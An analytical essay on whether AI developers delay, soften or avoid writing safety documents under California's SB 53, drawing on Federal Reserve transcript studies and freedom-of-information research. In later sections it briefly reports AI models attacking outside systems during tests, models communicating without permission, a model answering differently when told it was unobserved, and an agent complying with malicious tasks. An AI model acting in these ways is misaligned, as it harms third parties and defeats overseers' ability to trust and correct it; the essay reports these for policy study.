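Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The card came out in mid-April, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found it meagre. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the company's policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available. The detailed report followed in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Sixty lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

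OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". In July, xAI launched Grok 4 without one, as Fortune (2025) reported, and published its first card in August.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the transparency report to appear at or before a model's deployment, as the National Law Review explains.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
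| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card in mid-April, longer report in late June | About 3 weeks, then 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Same month |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Disputed |
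| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

Most gaps between a model's release and its safety documents have been short since SB 53 took effect, but it isn't clear that the law is the reason. Google and xAI had already caught up by November 2025, before the law took effect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the same month for its publication and the model's release, and Google also published a *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the model's launch. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 that September, so both companies may have been preparing for it, or they may have wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

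The longest delay for a first card came after SB 53 took effect. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet* dates the public beta to 17 February 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, notes that the model was already available in its consumer apps. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate a model, so xAI might argue that the beta was exempt, but that would be hard to argue for an app open to consumers.

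For the next model, the gap was six days. *Model Drop*, a newsletter post, found no card at launch, which Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, dates to 8 July for users of the coding tool Cursor and 9 July for everyone else. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has the date 14 July. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI.)

Ten releases are too few to establish a trend, and several are in the table because someone complained about them. The developers also date the cards themselves. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* reported that Grok 4.6 shipped without a card, but the card bears the launch date. Google's *Model cards* list gives a single "published or updated" date for each card. The date for Gemini 4 Argon is that of an update on 13 October 2026, so the list doesn't show when the card first appeared.

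### Whether fear of rivals explains the delays

The Grok 4.20 card contains little that a competitor could copy, which is evidence against the idea that xAI held it back to protect secrets. The card is eight pages long and consists mostly of scores on public tests, such as multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Its descriptions of methods are short. For example, xAI explains that it uses a language model to judge bad behaviour during training and lowers the reward accordingly.

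Some of the results are embarrassing. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks in a test of AI agents, and had become more vulnerable to operator instructions that encouraged misuse. But xAI did publish these results, so a delay would have helped only if fewer people were paying attention by April.

A lack of staff time is a more plausible explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies on safety, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company also reports most results for the final version of a model, so its staff can't finish the card until the model is ready. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) did come out on launch day, but five days later the company corrected the results of four tests, including one on honesty and one on self-harm.

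The same card describes two things competitors might well want to know: how earlier Grok models generated training examples for the new one, and which kinds of task the company used in reinforcement learning. If the company had mainly been worried about rivals, it would presumably have removed those details before it delayed a list of refusal rates.

Staff time is a weaker excuse for Google, which is far larger and said it had completed its tests before launch. Google seems to have chosen to release the model first and document it later. Competition probably influenced that choice, because being first to market is valuable, but that motive has nothing to do with what rivals could learn from the card. Security doesn't explain the delay well either, since information that would help an attacker in March would usually still help in April. One exception would be a flaw that Google needed a few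 weeks to fix.

OpenAI avoided having to publish a report for GPT-4.1 by deciding that the model wasn't in the category that needs one. SB 53 sets a computing-power threshold, so a developer can no longer rely on its own idea of what counts as frontier.

### What a few weeks are worth

Suppose rivals would need 26 weeks to work out a developer's method on their own, but only four weeks to adopt it after reading about it. If the developer publishes a card describing the method when it launches the model, it loses 22 weeks of its lead. Each week it delays the card reduces that loss by a week. If rivals would have worked out the method in ten weeks, the developer loses only six weeks by publishing at launch, and a short delay avoids most or all of that loss.

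| Lead if the method stays secret | Weeks lost if the card appears at launch | 3 weeks late | 7 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 22 | 19 | 15 |
| 10 weeks | 6 | 3 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap as long as the one for Grok 4.20 could remove the whole proprietary cost of publishing when leads are short. It could also remove most of the public benefit. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, so a Grok 4.5 card published seven weeks late would have appeared two weeks after the model was replaced.

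A developer can also delay the model itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed a release in November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A developer that delays a model loses all of that model's sales in the meantime, while publishing a card on time only gives rivals whatever they can learn from it. At least one leading developer was therefore willing to give up six weeks of sales for safety, though a company that is behind or has less money might not be.

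### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 involved a system card that was published on time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) came out on 5 February with a coding model, the first that the company had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

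OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

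Whoever is right, the dispute may give other developers a reason to publish vaguer documents. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework contained a specific promise and the card contained enough detail to check it. OpenAI's defence relied on the least precise part of the text.

A week later, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article about the Midas Project's findings, reports Google's reply that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. Seven days after the update, it released Gemini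 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used a frontier model for a week with only its predecessor's model card available, and the report was also late under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public, citing its assurances that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. A developer therefore has reason to be careful about what it promises in public, whether or not a disclosure law requires the promise.

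### What developers leave out

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Leading developers have rarely named competition openly as a reason for withholding information. The two reasons are hard to separate, because the same details could help both a rival and someone building a dangerous model.

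Developers appear to have become less open since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers asked companies to report on indicators covering how a model is built, the model itself and its effects once people use it. They then scored the answers and gave companies a chance to respond. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

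The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The researchers replaced many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every company prepared a report, which often revealed new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Scores also fell at companies the index had covered before, by 5 points at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta, but the new indicators affect these comparisons too.

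Individual disclosures are better evidence. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Its 2024 figure for computing power was less than 1% of SB 53's threshold, so the company was very unlikely to be hiding a lead over its competitors.

The topics companies omit are better evidence of their motives than the average is. They were least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Rivals would like to know all of these, but training data also creates legal risk. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A competitor would gain little from that information, while customers might learn that the scores were too high, so embarrassment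 explains this omission better than competition does.

Europe's experience also suggests that legal risk affects what developers disclose. The AI Act requires them to publish summaries of their training data. When the EU's powers to fine them took effect in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Some developers may not have used those sources for these models, but a company trying only to keep secrets from rivals would have little reason to omit sources that the lawsuits had already made public.

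The judge in xAI's lawsuit refused to suspend California's training-data law, finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). European courts ruled similarly against drug companies.

IBM scored high, but it sells mainly to businesses, which often want documentation, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. Its score is therefore weak evidence that companies in that race can be open without falling behind. The members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

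Developers also withhold research they have no legal duty to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the aim was to stay ahead of competitors. Their account is some of the most direct evidence of proprietary cost at an AI developer. But one employee also described two blocked papers. One would have shown Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The other was about weaknesses in ChatGPT, and the employee said the company feared it would look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, the company used its reviews to protect its reputation as well as its secrets.

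### How vague the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Many developers wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could allow standards to fall across the industry. Publication would make this easier, because a developer can't match a rival's lower standard without knowing what it is.

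The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best published practice on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Subject | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

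Governance has the largest gap in the table, yet a rival learns almost nothing useful from the name of the executive who can stop a release. If developers were vague mainly to protect secrets, they should fall furthest short on technical subjects instead. At least one competitor has already published something better on each point, so a company can clearly write about each one in a way it finds acceptable.

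But a company can score low without hiding anything. Most companies scored zero for having a dedicated risk officer, and many may not have one. Stelling and colleagues scored the content of the documents rather than the companies' practices, and admit that some of their judgments were subjective. Risk analysis could also have the smallest gap because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, as xAI found in 2025. Its August framework barred releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch objected that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. AI Lab Watch noticed the breach,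 and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it rewrote for SB 53 at the end of that year, mentions monitoring public conversations with Grok on X and "rapidly responding" to risks. Nobody could easily prove that xAI had broken a promise like that. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found nothing in xAI's procedures that tied a breach of a threshold to a decision about release.

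### Anthropic's promises before and after SB 53

Readers can compare versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy over time because METR's *Published company policies* keeps every one. The last version before SB 53 took effect was 2.2, from May 2025. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

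| Document | Date | Enforceable as the SB 53 framework? | What happens if safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | No | Anthropic pauses |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Yes | No binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | February 2026 | No | No commitment to pause |

Gallagher thinks the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, and points out that it covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, the protection of model weights, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

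Rivals could still read the more detailed policy on Anthropic's website, so secrecy can't explain why the compliance framework leaves details out. Anthropic's only gain from omitting them was that the state couldn't enforce them. This is the clearest case of a developer writing in general terms for a reason other than proprietary cost. The reason is understandable, since a company may be willing to aim for something without wanting to risk a fine each time it fails.

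Legal risk is a much weaker explanation for the change in version 3.0, because the pause had been in the voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to one could force a costly slowdown. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

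Competition weakened Anthropic's policy because keeping a promise that rivals hadn't made put the company at a disadvantage. It would have faced that disadvantage even if no rival had read the document. In the same month, Anthropic published a long risk report that told the public more about its models, although it was now promising less about what it would do.

By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. It found that frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth". Google's framework now covers the use of models inside the company, a subject that SB 53 requires frameworks to address. The law may therefore have led developers to cover more subjects without making their promises firmer.

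Anthropic has also been revising its policy more often. METR's archive has four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February 2026 onwards. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons only for a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer could soften its wording in small steps and decide each time that the change was too minor to explain.

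## Whether publication changes what is written down

A developer that redacts, delays or softens its public documents may still keep a frank internal record. SB 53 requires it to keep the full text of anything it redacts, so a court can demand the missing passage, and a reviewer such as METR can read it and tell the public whether it matters. But if an employee has a doubt about a safety test and never writes it down, outsiders have no record to request, and the executives who decide whether to release the model may not hear of the doubt either. A chilling effect of this kind could therefore do more damage than redaction. It is also very hard to measure, because researchers have no record of the doubts that employees left out.

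### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the 19 officials who meet to set the main US interest rate. Staff at the Federal Reserve had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

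Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew their words would be made public. The case also resembles the argument about AI documents, because the transcripts already existed and cost little to publish. But the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the committee couldn't work well if members feared that their half-formed ideas would soon become public.

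Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this with Fed meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded in turn, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member disagreed aloud with the proposal. They report in their summary that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they also examined the votes, which the Fed had always published. Releasing the transcripts therefore shouldn't have changed how members voted, and in their statistical model it didn't.

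Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give simple counts from Meade's data for the members entitled to vote.

| Voting members, 32 meetings in each period | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Voted against it | 35 | 13 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Votes against Greenspan fell even more steeply, although publishing the transcripts revealed nothing new about those votes. This suggests that members were agreeing more for other reasons as well. Gardner and Woolley (2017) offer two: new members tended to be moderates, and Greenspan may have tried harder to get agreement. Easier decisions are a less likely explanation, because Swank and colleagues found that the Fed changed its interest rate twice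 as often in the second period and that some of the increases were unpopular with the Clinton administration.

### More preparation, fewer questions

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the text of the same meetings. They separated the discussion of the state of the economy, which members have had weeks to prepare for, from the one in which members react to the chairman's proposal. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the existence of the transcripts became public, over the four years before and the four years after.

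| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members were giving longer speeches with more data and asking each other fewer questions. Some of this may be unrelated to reputation. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions, and monetary economics was becoming more technical anyway.

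Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Veterans of the Fed already have a reputation, while newcomers still have to earn one, so publication should change newcomers' behaviour more. Editing or a recession should affect both groups about equally. Before 1993, the average member cited 8.3 numbers when discussing the economy. After 1993, that count rose by an extra 0.21 for each year less of Fed experience a member had. The rise was therefore about 4.2 numbers larger for a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague, a difference of about half the earlier average. Newcomers also raised a wider range of subjects in this part of the meeting, presumably because they had prepared more.

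In the discussion of the interest rate, newcomers became more timid. Relative to veterans, the number of statements they made fell by 34% of the earlier average, and the number of questions they asked fell by 52%. They covered fewer subjects, and their choice of subjects became slightly more typical of members who agreed with Greenspan.

Both findings have weak points. The researchers found no change in predicted disagreement for the committee as a whole. When they applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement, the result was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as a finding. The evidence that members asked fewer questions is stronger than the evidence that they disagreed less. When the researchers repeated their analysis of preparation as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose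 by about as much at that false date, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Part of the apparent gain in preparation may therefore have been under way before anyone knew about the transcripts.

Hansen and colleagues weighed the gain against the loss by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. They conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This is a reasonable inference about how much useful information newcomers brought, but it doesn't show that the Fed set better interest rates.

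Gardner and Woolley found smaller effects. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases used in reasoning. These appeared in 14.3% of sentences before publication and 18.6% afterwards, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they accounted for the chairman and economic conditions, publication made no significant difference. Members used fewer informal contractions at first, but that effect mostly wore off. Counting words could easily miss a chilling effect, though, because a member can read out a closely reasoned statement and still leave out what worries them most.

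### When the recorder is off

Although the Fed's members couldn't stop their meetings from being taped, they could talk beforehand. Swank and colleagues argue that experts who care about their reputations will respond to open meetings by settling their differences in private first. Greenspan had predicted this to Congress. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, later described a Monday gathering of governors as a much truer exchange of ideas than the formal meeting the next day. But Meyer joined after the transcripts became public, so he couldn't say whether such gatherings had been rarer before.

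Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks explain their results. The effects were stronger among the heads of the Fed's regional banks, who worked outside Washington and had less chance to talk informally with the chairman.

The Bank of England is a clearer case of people choosing not to make a record. In 2014 it asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its practices, and then agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after eight years. According to Warsh in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), the Bank releases transcripts of the second day, when members explain their decisions, but no longer records the first round of discussion. The public didn't lose much, because the Bank had previously destroyed its recordings soon after each meeting, according to The Independent. The permanent record now covers the decision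 but not the argument that led to it.

Warsh now chairs the Fed and has argued for the same arrangement there, saying that officials hedge when they know they are being recorded. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also made members prepare better. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that a Fed task force is reviewing the minutes and transcripts, and that Warsh expected its recommendations by the end of 2026.

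Fed members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside the Fed would read their words for five years. Delaying publication by a few months might make an AI developer's technical secrets out of date, but on this evidence it wouldn't make the staff who write about risks any more candid.

### Why British officials changed less

Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in 2005, lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. Critics expected officials to stop giving frank advice in writing. *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010), the first systematic evaluation of the law, found little sign that they had. A related article, *The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall* (Hazell and Glover, 2011), drew on a two-year study that also covered ministers' accountability and the civil service's neutrality.

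Worthy and Hazell report in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that an official commission later reached a similarly favourable view, concluding to some surprise that the Act was "generally working well". Worthy told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the law had had little effect on the quality of government decisions, but that its influence would be hard to detect because so many other things affect those decisions.

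An article in PoliticsHome describes the chilling effect as "hard to trace" and reports signs that some officials keep better records because of the Freedom of Information Act. It is more critical of politicians. Advisers were encouraging them to use Post-it notes as early as 2005, several ministers conducted government business by private email, and senior politicians' WhatsApp messages from the Covid pandemic have gone missing. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, warns that private channels like these could undermine the law's benefits.

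The British and American findings don't necessarily conflict. A Fed member knew that every word would appear under their own name on a predictable date. A British official knows only that somebody might ask for a document, and that the department might be entitled to refuse because the Act has exemptions for policy-making and frank advice. Officials also need records because a colleague may have to take over the work, and because a written note of their advice protects them if a minister ignores it and things go wrong.

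The methods differ too. The British researchers relied heavily on interviews, and an official who had stopped writing things down might not admit it. The researchers also had no secret recordings from before 2005 to compare with what came later. The Fed studies could detect changes in behaviour that the members themselves might not have noticed.

Staff at AI developers who draft a system card know that the public will read it. Their internal messages normally stay private, but a court, a regulator or an evaluator may ask for them later. SB 53 penalises materially misleading statements, and an internal message that contradicts a published assessment could help to prove that the assessment was misleading. This gives a company good reason to correct the assessment, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing such messages.

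### Companies that avoid making evidence

In the 1990s, American companies argued that they would inspect their own factories for pollution more often if the results couldn't be used against them. More than 20 states responded with laws that kept a company's environmental audits out of court, or waived penalties for violations it found and reported itself. If fear of exposure had been preventing many audits, companies in those states should have done more of them. In a 1998 evaluation, the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear difference in auditing between states that had such laws and states that didn't.

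In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that the threat of punishment affected whether companies reported their own violations. They studied a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that do so. Factories were more likely to report if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other action against them, and if the law protected them from prosecution over what they reported. But the study measured reported violations, and a company that had deliberately avoided looking for violations would have had none to report.

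Google went further to limit what outsiders could find. Employees could hold internal chats that the system deleted after 24 hours, and Google let this continue even when antitrust lawsuits gave it a legal duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that it had failed in that duty. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, was "taken aback by the lengths" to which it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. The company had trained employees to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Mehta imposed no penalty for the deletions. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, hearing a case about online advertising, also criticised the practice. Google maintained that it took its duty to preserve evidence seriously.

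The accusations against Meta concern safety research, so they are closer to what an AI developer might do. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. They said Meta's lawyers had screened and restricted research, and Sattizahn said the company had ordered evidence to be deleted. By their account, Meta tightened its control over research after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021.

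Meta denied this. It said that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the division that makes these products. That figure shows that research continued, but not which questions the lawyers had ruled out. It is also unclear from the former employees' documents how common such interference was. If their account is right, the 2021 leak informed the public but led Meta to learn less about its own products afterwards.

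### Fear of lawsuits and fear of rivals

None of these companies seems to have been hiding anything from competitors. A company that only wants to keep a discovery from its rivals can write it down and restrict access to the file. A company has a reason not to write something down when it expects that someone, usually a court or a regulator, could force it to hand over the file. Even then, a judge can order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, but the other side can still use an embarrassing memo to help win its case.

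Lawsuits and competition overlap. Epic Games, one of the companies that sued Google, wanted to run a competing app store. A developer might also avoid writing a full account of a valuable training method because an employee could take it to a rival, but that risk exists whether or not the law requires publication. The drug companies that left secrets out of their trial reports presumably still had them in their own files.

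If a disclosure law leads AI developers to record less, the reason will probably be mostly legal risk and only slightly fear of helping competitors. Letting developers redact more trade secrets wouldn't help much. Legal protection for candid internal assessments might, but experience with environmental audits gives little reason to expect a large effect, and the protection would make it harder for the public to hold a careless company to account.

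### What AI developers' staff can see happening

Since the summer of 2026, developers have had several reminders that outsiders will use their words against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's public assurances and also lets the state demand internal records. Employees may therefore become more careful about what they write in private too.

Representative Greg Casar likewise used Anthropic's own admissions to criticise it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Casar led a letter asking for the logs and for answers to a list of questions. Anthropic said in its reply on 24 August that the earliest incident took place in April, and that it began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called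 the reply insufficient and concluded that nothing in it suggested Anthropic would ever have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

Most of Casar's complaints were about what Anthropic had left out, and the letter cited OpenAI's full technical report as the standard to meet. A shorter reply would probably not have pleased Casar more, though a lawyer might take the exchange as proof that openness only invites more questions.

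Casar also highlighted OpenAI's acknowledgement in its report that an internal team had noticed its models communicating without permission in late May, but that nobody had passed on how significant this was. A warning that a company ignored looks worse in court than no warning. Managers who understand this could act on warnings faster, or they could make it clear that they would rather not receive them in writing.

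OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raises a related concern about what staff will tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports Korbak's account that the stated problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

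Public accounts don't settle who is right. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke rules that any company with secrets would enforce. Their colleagues might still become more guarded with evaluators, because they may not know exactly what they are allowed to share. That would change what staff tell outsiders, but nobody has shown that they now record less, and no disclosure law caused the dismissals.

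### What Anthropic found when an evaluator asked

Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed in its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did during tests, but missed a set in which the model had also been able to reach the internet. It found these in August while gathering material for METR to investigate, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

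After the closer look, Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as nearer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and admits it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It published the full transcript of the incident it found most worrying.

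Anthropic was preparing to show these records to a reviewer, and no law required it to publish them, so the episode is better evidence for outside review than for compulsory publication. But OpenAI's July disclosure was public, and the timing suggests that it prompted Anthropic's first search. If so, publication by one developer led a competitor to find a danger in its own files. Anthropic would probably not have had that benefit if OpenAI had reported confidentially to a regulator, unless the regulator had passed the report on.

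The episode also shows how AI developers differ from the Federal Reserve or a government department. Software logs their most important evidence automatically, whether or not an employee feels safe writing a memo. The company can still decide how long to keep the logs, whether to search them and what to write about the results. A model's own explanations may also depend on the audience. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

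No study has yet measured what AI developers record before and after a law makes them publish. A researcher could compare internal risk assessments from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, checking how often they mention unresolved doubts, how many staff disagree in writing and how soon the company deletes its messages. Smaller developers, which have lighter duties, could serve as a comparison group. Developers would have to give the researcher access to private files, and those that agreed would probably be the ones with the least to hide. It would also be hard to isolate the law's effect, because the incidents, the lawsuit and the dismissals all came within a year of the law, and any of them could have made staff more careful about what they write.
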